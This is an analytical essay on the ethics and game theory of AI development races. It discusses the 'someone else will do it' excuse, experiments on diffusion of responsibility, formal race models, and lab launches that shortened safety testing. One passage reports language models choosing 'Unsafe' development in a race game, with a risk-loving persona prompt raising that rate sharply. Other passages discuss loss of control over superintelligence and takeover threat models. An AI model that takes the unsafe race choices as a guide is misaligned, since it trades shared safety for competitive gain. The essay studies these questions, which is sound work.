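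The obvious reply is that George would keep his integrity by letting a more zealous chemist harm people. Williams accepted that the number of victims can matter. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot but will free nineteen of them if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. So the harm a rival would do can outweigh integrity if it is bad enough. Integrity also belongs to individual people. It might justify an engineer in turning down a job at a frontier lab, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the lab or a government should hold back.

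Glover looked for an answer within consequentialism. He first rejected the popular question "What if everybody did that?" The philosopher David Lyons had argued that a full description of the act must include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. With that fact included, asking what would happen if everyone *in that position* accepted gives the same answer as asking about one person. Ignoring what others will do can be dangerous. A state might disarm because the world would be better if all states did, and its armed neighbors might then destroy it.

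Glover thought the side effects of taking the job offered a more promising answer. The scientist could do something useful instead, while a replacement who doesn't care about usefulness probably would not. Taking the job makes the work more respectable among colleagues, and refusing it on principle makes it less so. Someone who refuses can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects, which Glover called spirals, reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

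He conceded that side effects don't always decide the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offer might have little influence and a lot to lose. Someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would be in a different position, because people would notice what he did. The leading AI labs, which make the most use of the excuse that someone else will do it anyway, are much more like Russell. Their rivals, investors and governments watch what they do, so the excuse is weakest in their case.

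#### Small shares and joint harms

A lab might say instead that its own work speeds up the field by only a few days, which nobody would notice. Glover answers with a story about a hundred armed bandits who each steal lunch from one of a hundred villagers. They feel guilty, so the following week each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager can detect the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each act counts as causing a fraction of the total harm. If a hundred decisions of similar size together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, each one accounts for between three and four days.

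This principle doesn't cover harms that one actor is enough to cause, which Derek Parfit addresses in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them both, nobody would have done wrong in killing him. Parfit argues that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The people who together cause the harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently.

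Parfit's principle fits two labs that both release a dangerous model. It is harder to apply when one lab acts and the other is only waiting, because the second lab has done nothing yet. But the first lab's excuse is no better in that case, just as an assassin who fires is a murderer even if a second assassin stood ready to fire.

Christopher Kutz reached a similar conclusion about larger groups in *Complicity* (2000). So many Allied aircraft bombed Dresden in February 1945 that no single crew made much difference to the destruction. Kutz argued that people are answerable for a harm when they intentionally take part in the project that causes it, however little they contribute. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the losses of the energy company Enron, judged himself similarly. If he had objected, he said, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

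These arguments are more useful for assigning blame than for deciding what to do next. X and Y share the blame for the death, but if X knows that Y is about to fire, X can't save the man just by lowering the gun. X would have to get Y to lower the other gun too.

### How people behave when they have the excuse

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), by Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech, describes a laboratory version of the problem with 252 participants in Bonn, mainly students. 124 of them decided alone. Each could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live for about two years. They had already watched a video of mice dying this way. The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Each member could still take €10 or nothing, but if anyone in the group took the money, all eight mice died.

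Of the people who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money, compared with 58.6 percent of those in groups. At least one person in every group took it, so the share of mice killed rose from 46 percent to 100 percent.

The experimenters explain this with a simple model. Let the €10 be worth 1 to a person, and let *c* be how much the deaths would trouble them on the same scale. Let *p* be their estimate of the chance that they are "pivotal", meaning that all seven others refuse and their own choice settles the outcome. Taking the money is worth 1 − *c*. Refusing is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*, because the mice still die if anyone else takes the money. Taking is therefore at least as good whenever *c* ≤ 1/*p*. For someone deciding alone, *p* is 1, so taking is at least as good only if the deaths trouble them no more than €10 pleases them. If *p* is one in ten, this holds even if the deaths trouble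 them ten times as much. Each person who takes the money also lowers *p* for the rest.

The subjects' choices did correlate with their beliefs about the others. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) calculated that people who rated their chance of being pivotal ten points higher were 8.4 points less likely to kill. Of the 17 who guessed that nobody else in their group would take the money, only one took it. But about 18 percent of those who were sure their choice made no difference still refused, as Williams would have wanted George to do.

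Falk and colleagues repeated the test with 481 people who could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent in groups of eight, where a single person keeping the money cancelled the whole €120 donation. In a second round, the group figure rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the figure for people deciding alone hardly changed.

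In another version, the group members chose in turn and could see what earlier members had done. Once someone had taken the money, nearly everyone after them took it too. Those who went first behaved much like people deciding alone, and 43.3 percent of them took the money. That share rose to 76.7 percent in the second round, after most had learned that the donation had been lost.

The excuse was factually correct for almost everyone who used it. Given how many people refused in the charity groups, the chance that all seven others would refuse was about 0.2 percent. Most people overestimated the chance that their own choice would matter. Paid observers with nothing at stake in the choice made similar estimates, which suggests that the subjects weren't inventing beliefs to suit themselves. Each person could reason correctly that refusing was pointless, but together they destroyed every donation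 in the groups that chose simultaneously. The situation has the same structure as Parfit's shooting example, with eight gunmen. The design also separates the replaceability claim from the competitive-loss claim, because a person who refused lost €10 whatever the others did and gave no rival an advantage.

In a market, a competitor can take the deal that a more scrupulous trader turns down. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) studied this in experiments reported in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. In a 2017 version of the paper, they reported that when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral, people did not use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, but when no such norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so instead. In the 2023 version, Bartling and Özdemir conclude only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the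 excuse.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that a norm could fail completely. Their traders earned money from deals that canceled donations for measles vaccines. The share who tried to make deals that did comparatively large harm for tiny gains was 16 percent when each person could trade only one unit, 32 percent when each could trade three, and 83 percent when any one trader could serve the whole market, so that nobody's refusal could reduce the harm. Participants considered the trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so they were breaking a norm that they still accepted.

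| Experiment | Selfish choices when one person's refusal could prevent harm | Selfish choices when others could cause it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, groups of eight | 46.0% | 58.6% |
| Charity, choosing at once | 39.7% | 58.3% |
| Charity, choosing in turn | 39.7% | 72.1% |
| Charity, first to choose in each group | 39.7% | 43.3% |
| Vaccine market, low-gain deals | 16% | 83% |

Two other explanations for the market result are less convincing. A few ruthless traders probably did not do most of the harm, because Ziegler and colleagues got the same result from a group made up only of people with middling scruples. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reran an older experiment in which people traded over the lives of mice, and concluded that repeated play, rather than the market, had eroded their morals. But Ziegler and colleagues had people decide alone as many times as others traded, so repetition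 cannot account for the difference between the two groups.

Merely hearing the excuse has a smaller effect. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) reports preliminary results from a survey experiment with 2,369 Germans. Participants chose between a cheap flight from Munich to Paris and a more expensive train. Those who read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat chose the flight 5.5 percentage points more often than those who read nothing. A similar sentence made people 5.4 points more likely to choose an ordinary T-shirt over an organic one, though this result was borderline, and had no clear effect on their choice of apples.

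Students deciding about €10 are in a very different position from a board deciding about a model worth billions. Still, the experiments suggest that the excuse is most persuasive when people feel fully replaceable, and perhaps when no settled norm condemns the act. Both conditions are common in AI, where competent people disagree about which models are too dangerous to build. The charity groups also suggest that the first lab to take a new kind of risk does harm beyond its own act, because it gives the labs that follow an excuse to do the same.

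### The race to the top

If George had taken the job to keep out the zealous chemist, he could have helped only by working slowly. In Dario Amodei's version of the safer-hands claim, a leading company can do more, because it can change how its rivals behave.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses "Race to the Top" to describe how a responsible company can improve the rest of the industry. He says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In his account, a company that publishes its safety methods lets competitors copy them. If it becomes known for responsible practices, it attracts good staff, and competitors have to match those practices. Sharing its analyses of the risks helps outsiders oversee the whole industry. In his main example, Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they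 turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

Amodei admits a "real tension" in the strategy. It works better for the company in the lead, but "being ahead also accelerates the field." He adds in a footnote that it still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

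In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing others into both, one toward better safety practices and the other toward superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade-off because he finds Anthropic's idea of top safety practices "still woefully inadequate". He also cites the footnote, arguing that a company that can get others to improve their practices from second place has less reason to be first. He likes the recruiting trick but suspects that it can mislead, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice that had little to do with their decision.

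A rough calculation shows what divides the two men. Let *b* be the chance of catastrophe if the careless rival gets there without the careful lab in the race, and *a* the lower chance if the careful lab gets there first. The careful lab comes first with probability *s*. If it doesn't, its example has still lowered the rival's risk by *d*. Its presence also speeds up the field, which adds *e* to the risk. Taking part then reduces the total risk by

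*s*(*b* − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*d* − *e*.

In an example with invented numbers, the risk is 10 percent if another lab comes first (*b*) and 6 percent if this lab does (*a*), and the lab has an even chance of coming first if it tries to lead. Its example lowers the risk by 1 percentage point when another lab comes first (*d*), and the faster pace it causes adds 2 points (*e*). Leading then lowers the risk by 2 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.5 points. A lab content to follow never comes first, but if its example lowers the risk by 0.8 points and it doesn't speed anyone up, following is better. If the faster pace adds only 1 point, leading lowers the risk by 1.5 points and becomes the better choice. Amodei's recruiting story is evidence that *d* is above zero, but he would need to show that *e* is small to justify being in front.

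The difference between *b* and *a* also needs defending. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that AI could not be built safely, but he believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, the careful lab's 6 percent might really be 9.5 percent, and there would be almost no benefit to having that lab in front.

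The calculation includes only the first system. If the careless rival finishes its own a few months later, the careful lab's victory has not removed the danger. Amodei's partial answer is that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. For example, Mythos Preview was used to repair software before attackers had similar tools. A stronger answer would be that whoever finishes first can stop everyone else, or at least stay permanently ahead.

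### What the winner would win

Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which makes most sense if being first brings a large and lasting advantage. In 2025 Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separated the American version of this idea into four claims:

1. Some possible AI system would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
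2. It would be good for the United States to have that advantage first.
3. The United States can build such a system soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Trying to build it is the best policy even after counting how rivals will respond.

People usually argue about the fourth claim and assume the rest. But someone can accept the first and doubt the third, and the second could be true even if the attempt leaves the United States worse off.

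The best argument that one side could gain a decisive advantage is that AI may soon do most AI research. Each system would then help build a better one, so progress would speed up and a short lead could matter much more. Suppose, for illustration, that capability can be measured on a single scale. If it doubles every year, a leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Mateusz replies that nobody knows what would set off such a process, how far it would go, or whether it would arrive in time to affect the contest between the United States and China.

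Even a very large lead may not give control. While the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Mateusz also cites American failures against much weaker opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have driven off outsiders who tried to make contact. Mateusz concedes that outsiders had little to gain there.

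These examples concern what a powerful country can do within the moral limits it accepts. The United States could have destroyed North Vietnam but could not make it a friendly democracy by acceptable means. A ruthless winner would accept fewer limits. So the examples weaken the hope that an American lead would spread American values, but they are less reassuring to anyone who fears what another government would do with the same lead.

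Astral Codex Ten doubts that ordinary technologies have lasting winners, and it also questions whether the winner's identity would matter even after an explosion of progress. It argues that there would be so much wealth that any ruler who was not a sadist could let everyone live well, and that a ruler who feared no revolt would have no reason to put people in camps. This is a guess about how unchecked rulers behave, and people living under one would have no remedy if it turned out to be wrong.

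If the third claim is false, the race could end with two heavily armed rivals and no winner. Mateusz compares this to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, with the added danger that one side might put AI in charge of its nuclear weapons. If the claim is true, a country that expects its rival to gain total power within months has a motive to attack first. Mateusz draws on *The Manhattan Trap*, in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify the race also imply the risk of such an attack, along with loss of control over the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

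Loss of control would hurt the winner too. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Mateusz quotes, calls the contest a "suicide race", meaning one that ruins both sides as soon as either finishes. On this view, it hardly matters which country builds the system, because no one would control it.

Tegmark's conclusion holds if losing control is nearly certain. At lower risks it still matters who wins, but less. Suppose a speaker values a future under their own country at 100, one under the rival at 60, and one under an uncontrolled system at 0. With a 20 percent chance of losing control whoever wins, the speaker's victory is worth 80 and the rival's 48, a difference of 32. If both sides hurry and the risk rises to 50 percent, the values fall to 50 and 30, a difference of 20. If only the speaker's side hurries, its risk might be 50 percent and the rival's 15. The speaker's victory is then worth 50 and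 the rival's 51, so even this speaker should prefer to let the rival go first.

The result depends heavily on valuing the rival's victory at 60. Someone who values it at 10 would still want to win at a 50 percent risk, and someone who considers it as bad as extinction would race at any risk short of certainty.

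## Working out whether racing is the best reply to a rival

Racing may be a bad choice even for an actor that cares only about its own future and dreads a rival's victory, because its choice affects what the rival does and how much danger they both face. Since December 2025, several researchers have published models of this problem in which every player is selfish. In some of these models, two competitors can slow down without a treaty, while in another even the prospect of human extinction doesn't deter anyone from racing.

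### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and public preparation, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or grows as that firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if only one had passed the threshold.

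Firm *i*, facing rival *j*, expects a payoff of

*Vᵢ* = ∫ e^(−*rt* − Λ(*t*)) × e^(α*Aᵢ*(*t*) − β*Aⱼ*(*t*)) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to infinity.

The first factor reduces the value of later profits, because the firm is impatient (*r*) and may not survive that long. Λ(*t*) is the total hazard accumulated by time *t*, and e^(−Λ(*t*)) is the chance that no disaster has happened by then. The second factor is the firm's profit at time *t*, which rises with its own capability *Aᵢ* at rate α and falls with the rival's capability *Aⱼ* at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally.

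Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ and both firms start at the threshold. If both pace, moving at speed *g* forever, they run no risk and their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β). If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β, but they face the hazard λ. Racing together therefore beats pacing together only if the extra growth, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is larger than λ.

If a firm instead expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing down reduces its growth by (1 − *g*)α, and the rival doesn't slow down in return. But if the firm is in the lead, slowing down still lets it avoid the hazard until the rival catches up, which is worthwhile when λ is larger than (1 − *g*)α.

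These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. The middle column gives the values for α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½. An equilibrium here is a pair of plans, one for each firm, where neither firm would gain by changing its plan while the other kept to its own, whatever position the firms were in.

| Hazard | Example | What selfish firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Either firm would gain by breaking a joint slowdown, even if the other raced in reply. |
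| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria. |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium. Always racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never did. |

When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

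In one of their examples from the middle region, the effective hazard is 0.9, *r* is 3, and one firm is at the threshold with a small lead. If it slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader for each unit of its present profit. Slowing until the rival catches up is worth 0.370 if the rival then paces too, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start again. Compared with racing, the leader is therefore about 7 percent better off if the attempt succeeds and about 1.5 percent worse off if it fails. Slowing down is worth more on average than racing forever if the chance that the rival will join in exceeds about 17 percent. The trial pause that Geoffrey Irving proposed is a gamble of this kind.

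In this region, each firm paces because it expects its rival to race otherwise, even though no contract requires either to do so. The threat of a race can therefore support restraint as well as undermine it.

When a firm pauses above the threshold, its existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up. A firm far above the threshold might have to wait so long, at such risk, that it would do better to keep racing. Pacing is therefore easier to start early. Faster safety work also helps, because it reduces what racing gains over pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example with a constant hazard, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.3, previously too low to support pacing, can then support it.

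### Hidden progress and mistrust

So far each firm has seen immediately what the other was doing. But labs use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. It keeps that lead afterwards because the rival's top speed is the same.

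In the middle region, pacing can then last only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers, the longest lag that works is about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, and about 0.20 at a constant hazard of 0.7. The closer the hazard is to the lower cutoff, the faster each firm must be able to detect cheating. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last with any lag.

For the version with a lag, Fudenberg and Koh use a looser test of equilibrium that checks only the path the firms are on. Under that test, joint racing remains a possible equilibrium at every level of risk, because a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone. The rival still sets the pace. They suggest that labs could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal research.

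At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said such an agreement was very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. In this model the danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when development stops.

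If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop even if its rival never advanced again. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Each firm may also suspect that the other is a type that never stops. When that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. When it is weak, two firms that are both willing to stop almost always do.

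This kind of trust is only a belief that the rival will stop when stopping is in its interest, and it doesn't require goodwill. Bessent showed very little of it when he said flatly that the Chinese "won't pause". Two governments that were each this sure the other wouldn't pause would race even if both were wrong. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster monitoring can destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, because a firm that will soon learn of its rival's stop may prefer to wait and stop second. The equilibrium returns once monitoring is fast enough.

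### A moratorium or a "suicide region"

Roussel and colleagues consider two states that choose once, at the same time, whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the advantage of being first. A catastrophe costs both states *C*, which can be larger than 1. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If a state that paused wins, there is none. State *i*'s expected payoff is

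P(*i* wins) × [*sᵢ* − (1 − *sᵢ*)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*sⱼ*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *sⱼ*)*C*],

where *s* is 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses.

Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1), and suppose that a catastrophe is one and a half times as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1.5). If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance depends on the technological uncertainty σ. With σ = 0.2 the racer's advantage is 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, and it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.75)), or 68 percent. The payoffs are then:

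- If both pause, each gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.50.
- If one races and the other pauses, the racer gets 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.5) = 0.42. The other state gets 0.32 × 1 − 0.68 × 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.17.
- If both race, each gets 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.225) − 0.5 × 0.225 = 0.20.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.17, 0.42 |
| **State races** | 0.42, 0.17 | 0.20, 0.20 |

This is an assurance game, in which pausing is the better choice if the chance that the rival will pause is above about 30 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, mutual racing is the only stable outcome when *C* is below 0.76. Mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable when *C* is between 0.76 and 2.16, and above 2.16 a state should pause whatever its rival does. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent of the value of winning (*W* = 0.7), the two cutoffs fall to 0.23 and 1.22.

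The states need not be equal. If the leader would win 80 percent of the time when both pause, and *C* is still 1.5, the leader should pause even if the laggard races. Pausing gets it 0.58, compared with 0.46 for racing. The laggard gains slightly by racing against a leader that pauses, getting 0.22 instead of 0.20. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The leader is right to expect the laggard to take advantage of its pause, but it still does better by pausing than by racing.

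Pausing is more attractive in this model than it might be in practice. A state that pauses can still win, and a joint pause always ends with somebody owning a safe superintelligence. A real moratorium might last for decades without producing one. The model also ends when the first state succeeds, but in reality the loser might carry on and build a dangerous system.

David Tan, a finance scholar, comes to a much darker conclusion. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states close to deploying AGI. Let *V* be its value, π the chance that it is safe, *D* the loss to each state in a catastrophe, and *I* the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

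leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison, and leading is better whenever π*V* is larger than *I*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *V* is 100, π is 0.8, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. The leader expects −130 and the follower −200, so each state hurries to deploy a system that it expects to make it worse off. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". It widens as *D* grows, because a larger catastrophe lowers the leader's expected payoff without reducing its advantage over the follower.

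Tan also shows that when a state believes its own system is safer than its rival's, its motive to deploy first grows by *D* multiplied by the believed difference in safety. With *D* at 1,000, a difference of 5 percentage points adds 50, and the increase is larger for those who fear the catastrophe more. This expresses the safer-hands claim in algebra, and the motive grows in the same way even when both sides are wrong about being safer.

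The cancellation depends on the rival deploying if the speaker doesn't. If both would wait, a state that doesn't lead gets 0 rather than −200, and neither state should deploy. Tan says explicitly that the model begins with the race under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. The model can therefore show how a selfish state should reply to a rival that is about to deploy, but not that such a rival exists. Anyone who uses it to defend racing still needs other evidence for the argument's first two premises.

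| | Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026 | Roussel and colleagues, May 2026 | Tan, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one actor reduce the danger alone? | Yes, while it leads | Yes, because it may win safely | No |
| What does the rival do? | Sees and responds | Chooses at the same time | Deploys regardless |
| What does second place bring? | Continuing but lower profits | Between nothing and as much as winning | Nothing, in the main case |
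| What does greater danger do? | Favors pacing | Favors pausing | Does not deter racing |

The value of second place matters a great deal even in Tan's model. If the follower received half the value of a safe system, neither state would have a reason to deploy first.

The last row of the table shows that the models make different predictions about what happens as people become more afraid. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed that year. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were raising the alarm. Tan's model predicts that alarm and speed will rise together. The moratorium model also fits this pattern if the people in charge are less afraid than the public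 and still put the cost below the cutoff. Polls of the public cannot show whether they do.

### Race games in the laboratory

Real people may not make these calculations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, analyzes the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff. It earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe development earned 1 and 0.6 respectively.

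From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winner could lose everything, including the earnings from earlier rounds. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 units with the maximum risk at its lowest level, 27 at the middle level and 7 at the highest.

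| Maximum risk | Expected units if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices, from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 7 | 56.4% |

Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but the players did not. The players' willingness to gamble, which the experimenters measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The rival's last move did predict them, and the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This result came from an unplanned analysis and doesn't prove that one move caused the next.

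The finding in the title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, has weaker support. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had played Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. After playing Unsafe themselves, players who were behind chose it less often. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

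Always playing Safe would have been a poor strategy too. Against a player who does this, a single Unsafe round wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race, playing Unsafe once earns about 99 units on average, even at the highest risk. Copying the rival's last move is a good defense, because the copier draws level one round later. Among the four simple strategies that Domingos and Han compared, starting Safe and then copying was the only equilibrium at the maximum risk of 90 percent. But copying requires seeing what the rival did. The players saw this after every round, whereas labs can't see it when rivals hide their models.

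Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and collected 60 sets of moves from each. In the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

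The human players also varied much more among themselves than the copies of any one model did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is much closer to a calculated cutoff than anything the human players did. Telling a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

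A valid answer doesn't show that a model analyzed the game correctly. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race and 17 percent of those that required calculating an expected payoff. An official who asked a language model whether to race might get an answer that depended mostly on the model and the wording of the question.

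In both experiments, only the winner could suffer a setback, so they test how people and models respond to competition, but not whether fear of a shared catastrophe would restrain them.

### Telling which game is being played

The human results support Grace's point that people may race even when racing is not in their interest. In the experiment, the value of racing together fell from 61 units to 7 as the risk increased, but the share of Unsafe choices fell by only about 8 percentage points. The players' moves alone therefore showed very little about whether racing was in their interest.

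Grace argues that this possibility is overlooked by two common excuses: that going fast justifies serious harm to other people, and that coordination is hopeless because the rival's incentives will keep it racing. If the rival is merely mistaken about its interests, someone might persuade it to stop. But until it changes its mind it will keep racing, and in an assurance game the best reply to a racing rival is to race. Grace's point is therefore a stronger argument for trying to persuade the rival than against racing in the meantime.

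To tell which game a speaker is in, a judge would first need the speaker's own estimates of the risk and of how much speed is gained by taking it. In the moratorium example, a 15 percent risk raised a racer's chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent. If the same gain came with only a 1 percent risk, the catastrophe would have to be 25 times as bad as winning is good for a joint pause to be stable, and 54 times as bad for pausing to be best whatever the rival did. A lab leader who publicly gives a risk of 15 percent and describes the outcome as extinction therefore has a much harder case to make for racing than an official who thinks the danger is tiny.

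The judge would also need to know how long a rival could run ahead before anyone noticed. Tan observes that reliable news that the rival is years away lets a leader take its time, but news that it is about to finish can set off a last sprint. The speaker's attitude to inspection is also evidence of whether it would slow down if others did. A lab that would do so gains by opening its internal work to inspectors on the same terms as its rivals, because this makes a joint slowdown easier to keep. If a lab says it wants a pause but resists inspection on those terms, it may be planning to race either way.

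The value of being first probably differs between the competition among labs and the competition among governments. The leading American labs kept overtaking one another in 2026, so they are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's two firms, where second place still brings profits, than to the competitors in Tan's race. A government that expects the first AGI to give its owner control over everyone else believes it is in Tan's race. A lab that uses the government's argument to defend its own release schedule would have to show that it would lose nearly everything by being second for a few months.

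## What labs have done when they feared being overtaken

By late 2022 Google had a capable chatbot and was keeping it from the public. It had shown the chatbot's language model, LaMDA, in May 2021. Two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, pressed for a public release. Google refused over safety and fairness concerns, and both left to found a start-up, Character.AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Three weeks later the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and on February 6, 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard.

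Google held back for eighteen months while no rival had a popular chatbot, but only about ten weeks after one did. That April, Bloomberg reported that unnamed employees who tried Bard before its launch had called it a pathological liar, and that Jen Gennai, who led the company's work on AI governance, had overruled a risk review that found Bard unready. Gennai replied that she had passed the reviewers' concerns to senior managers, who chose a limited, experimental launch.

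Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved even faster, launching a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7. Within ten days the chatbot had insulted and threatened several users, and Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. The New York Times later quoted an internal email in which a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. With only a few percent of the search market, Microsoft was trying to take Google's position rather than keep its own, so the competitive-loss claim fits Google's behavior better.

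OpenAI presented its model GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, unnamed employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had sent invitations to the launch party before the testers finished. The Wall Street Journal later put the time at nine days and reported, citing unnamed people, that executives wanted to get ahead of Google's event. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

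### Testing time and safety documents since 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's model o3, while testers of GPT-4 had been given six months. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The best evidence came from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which said publicly, under its own name, that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple supporting software, so the model might be able to do more than the tests showed.

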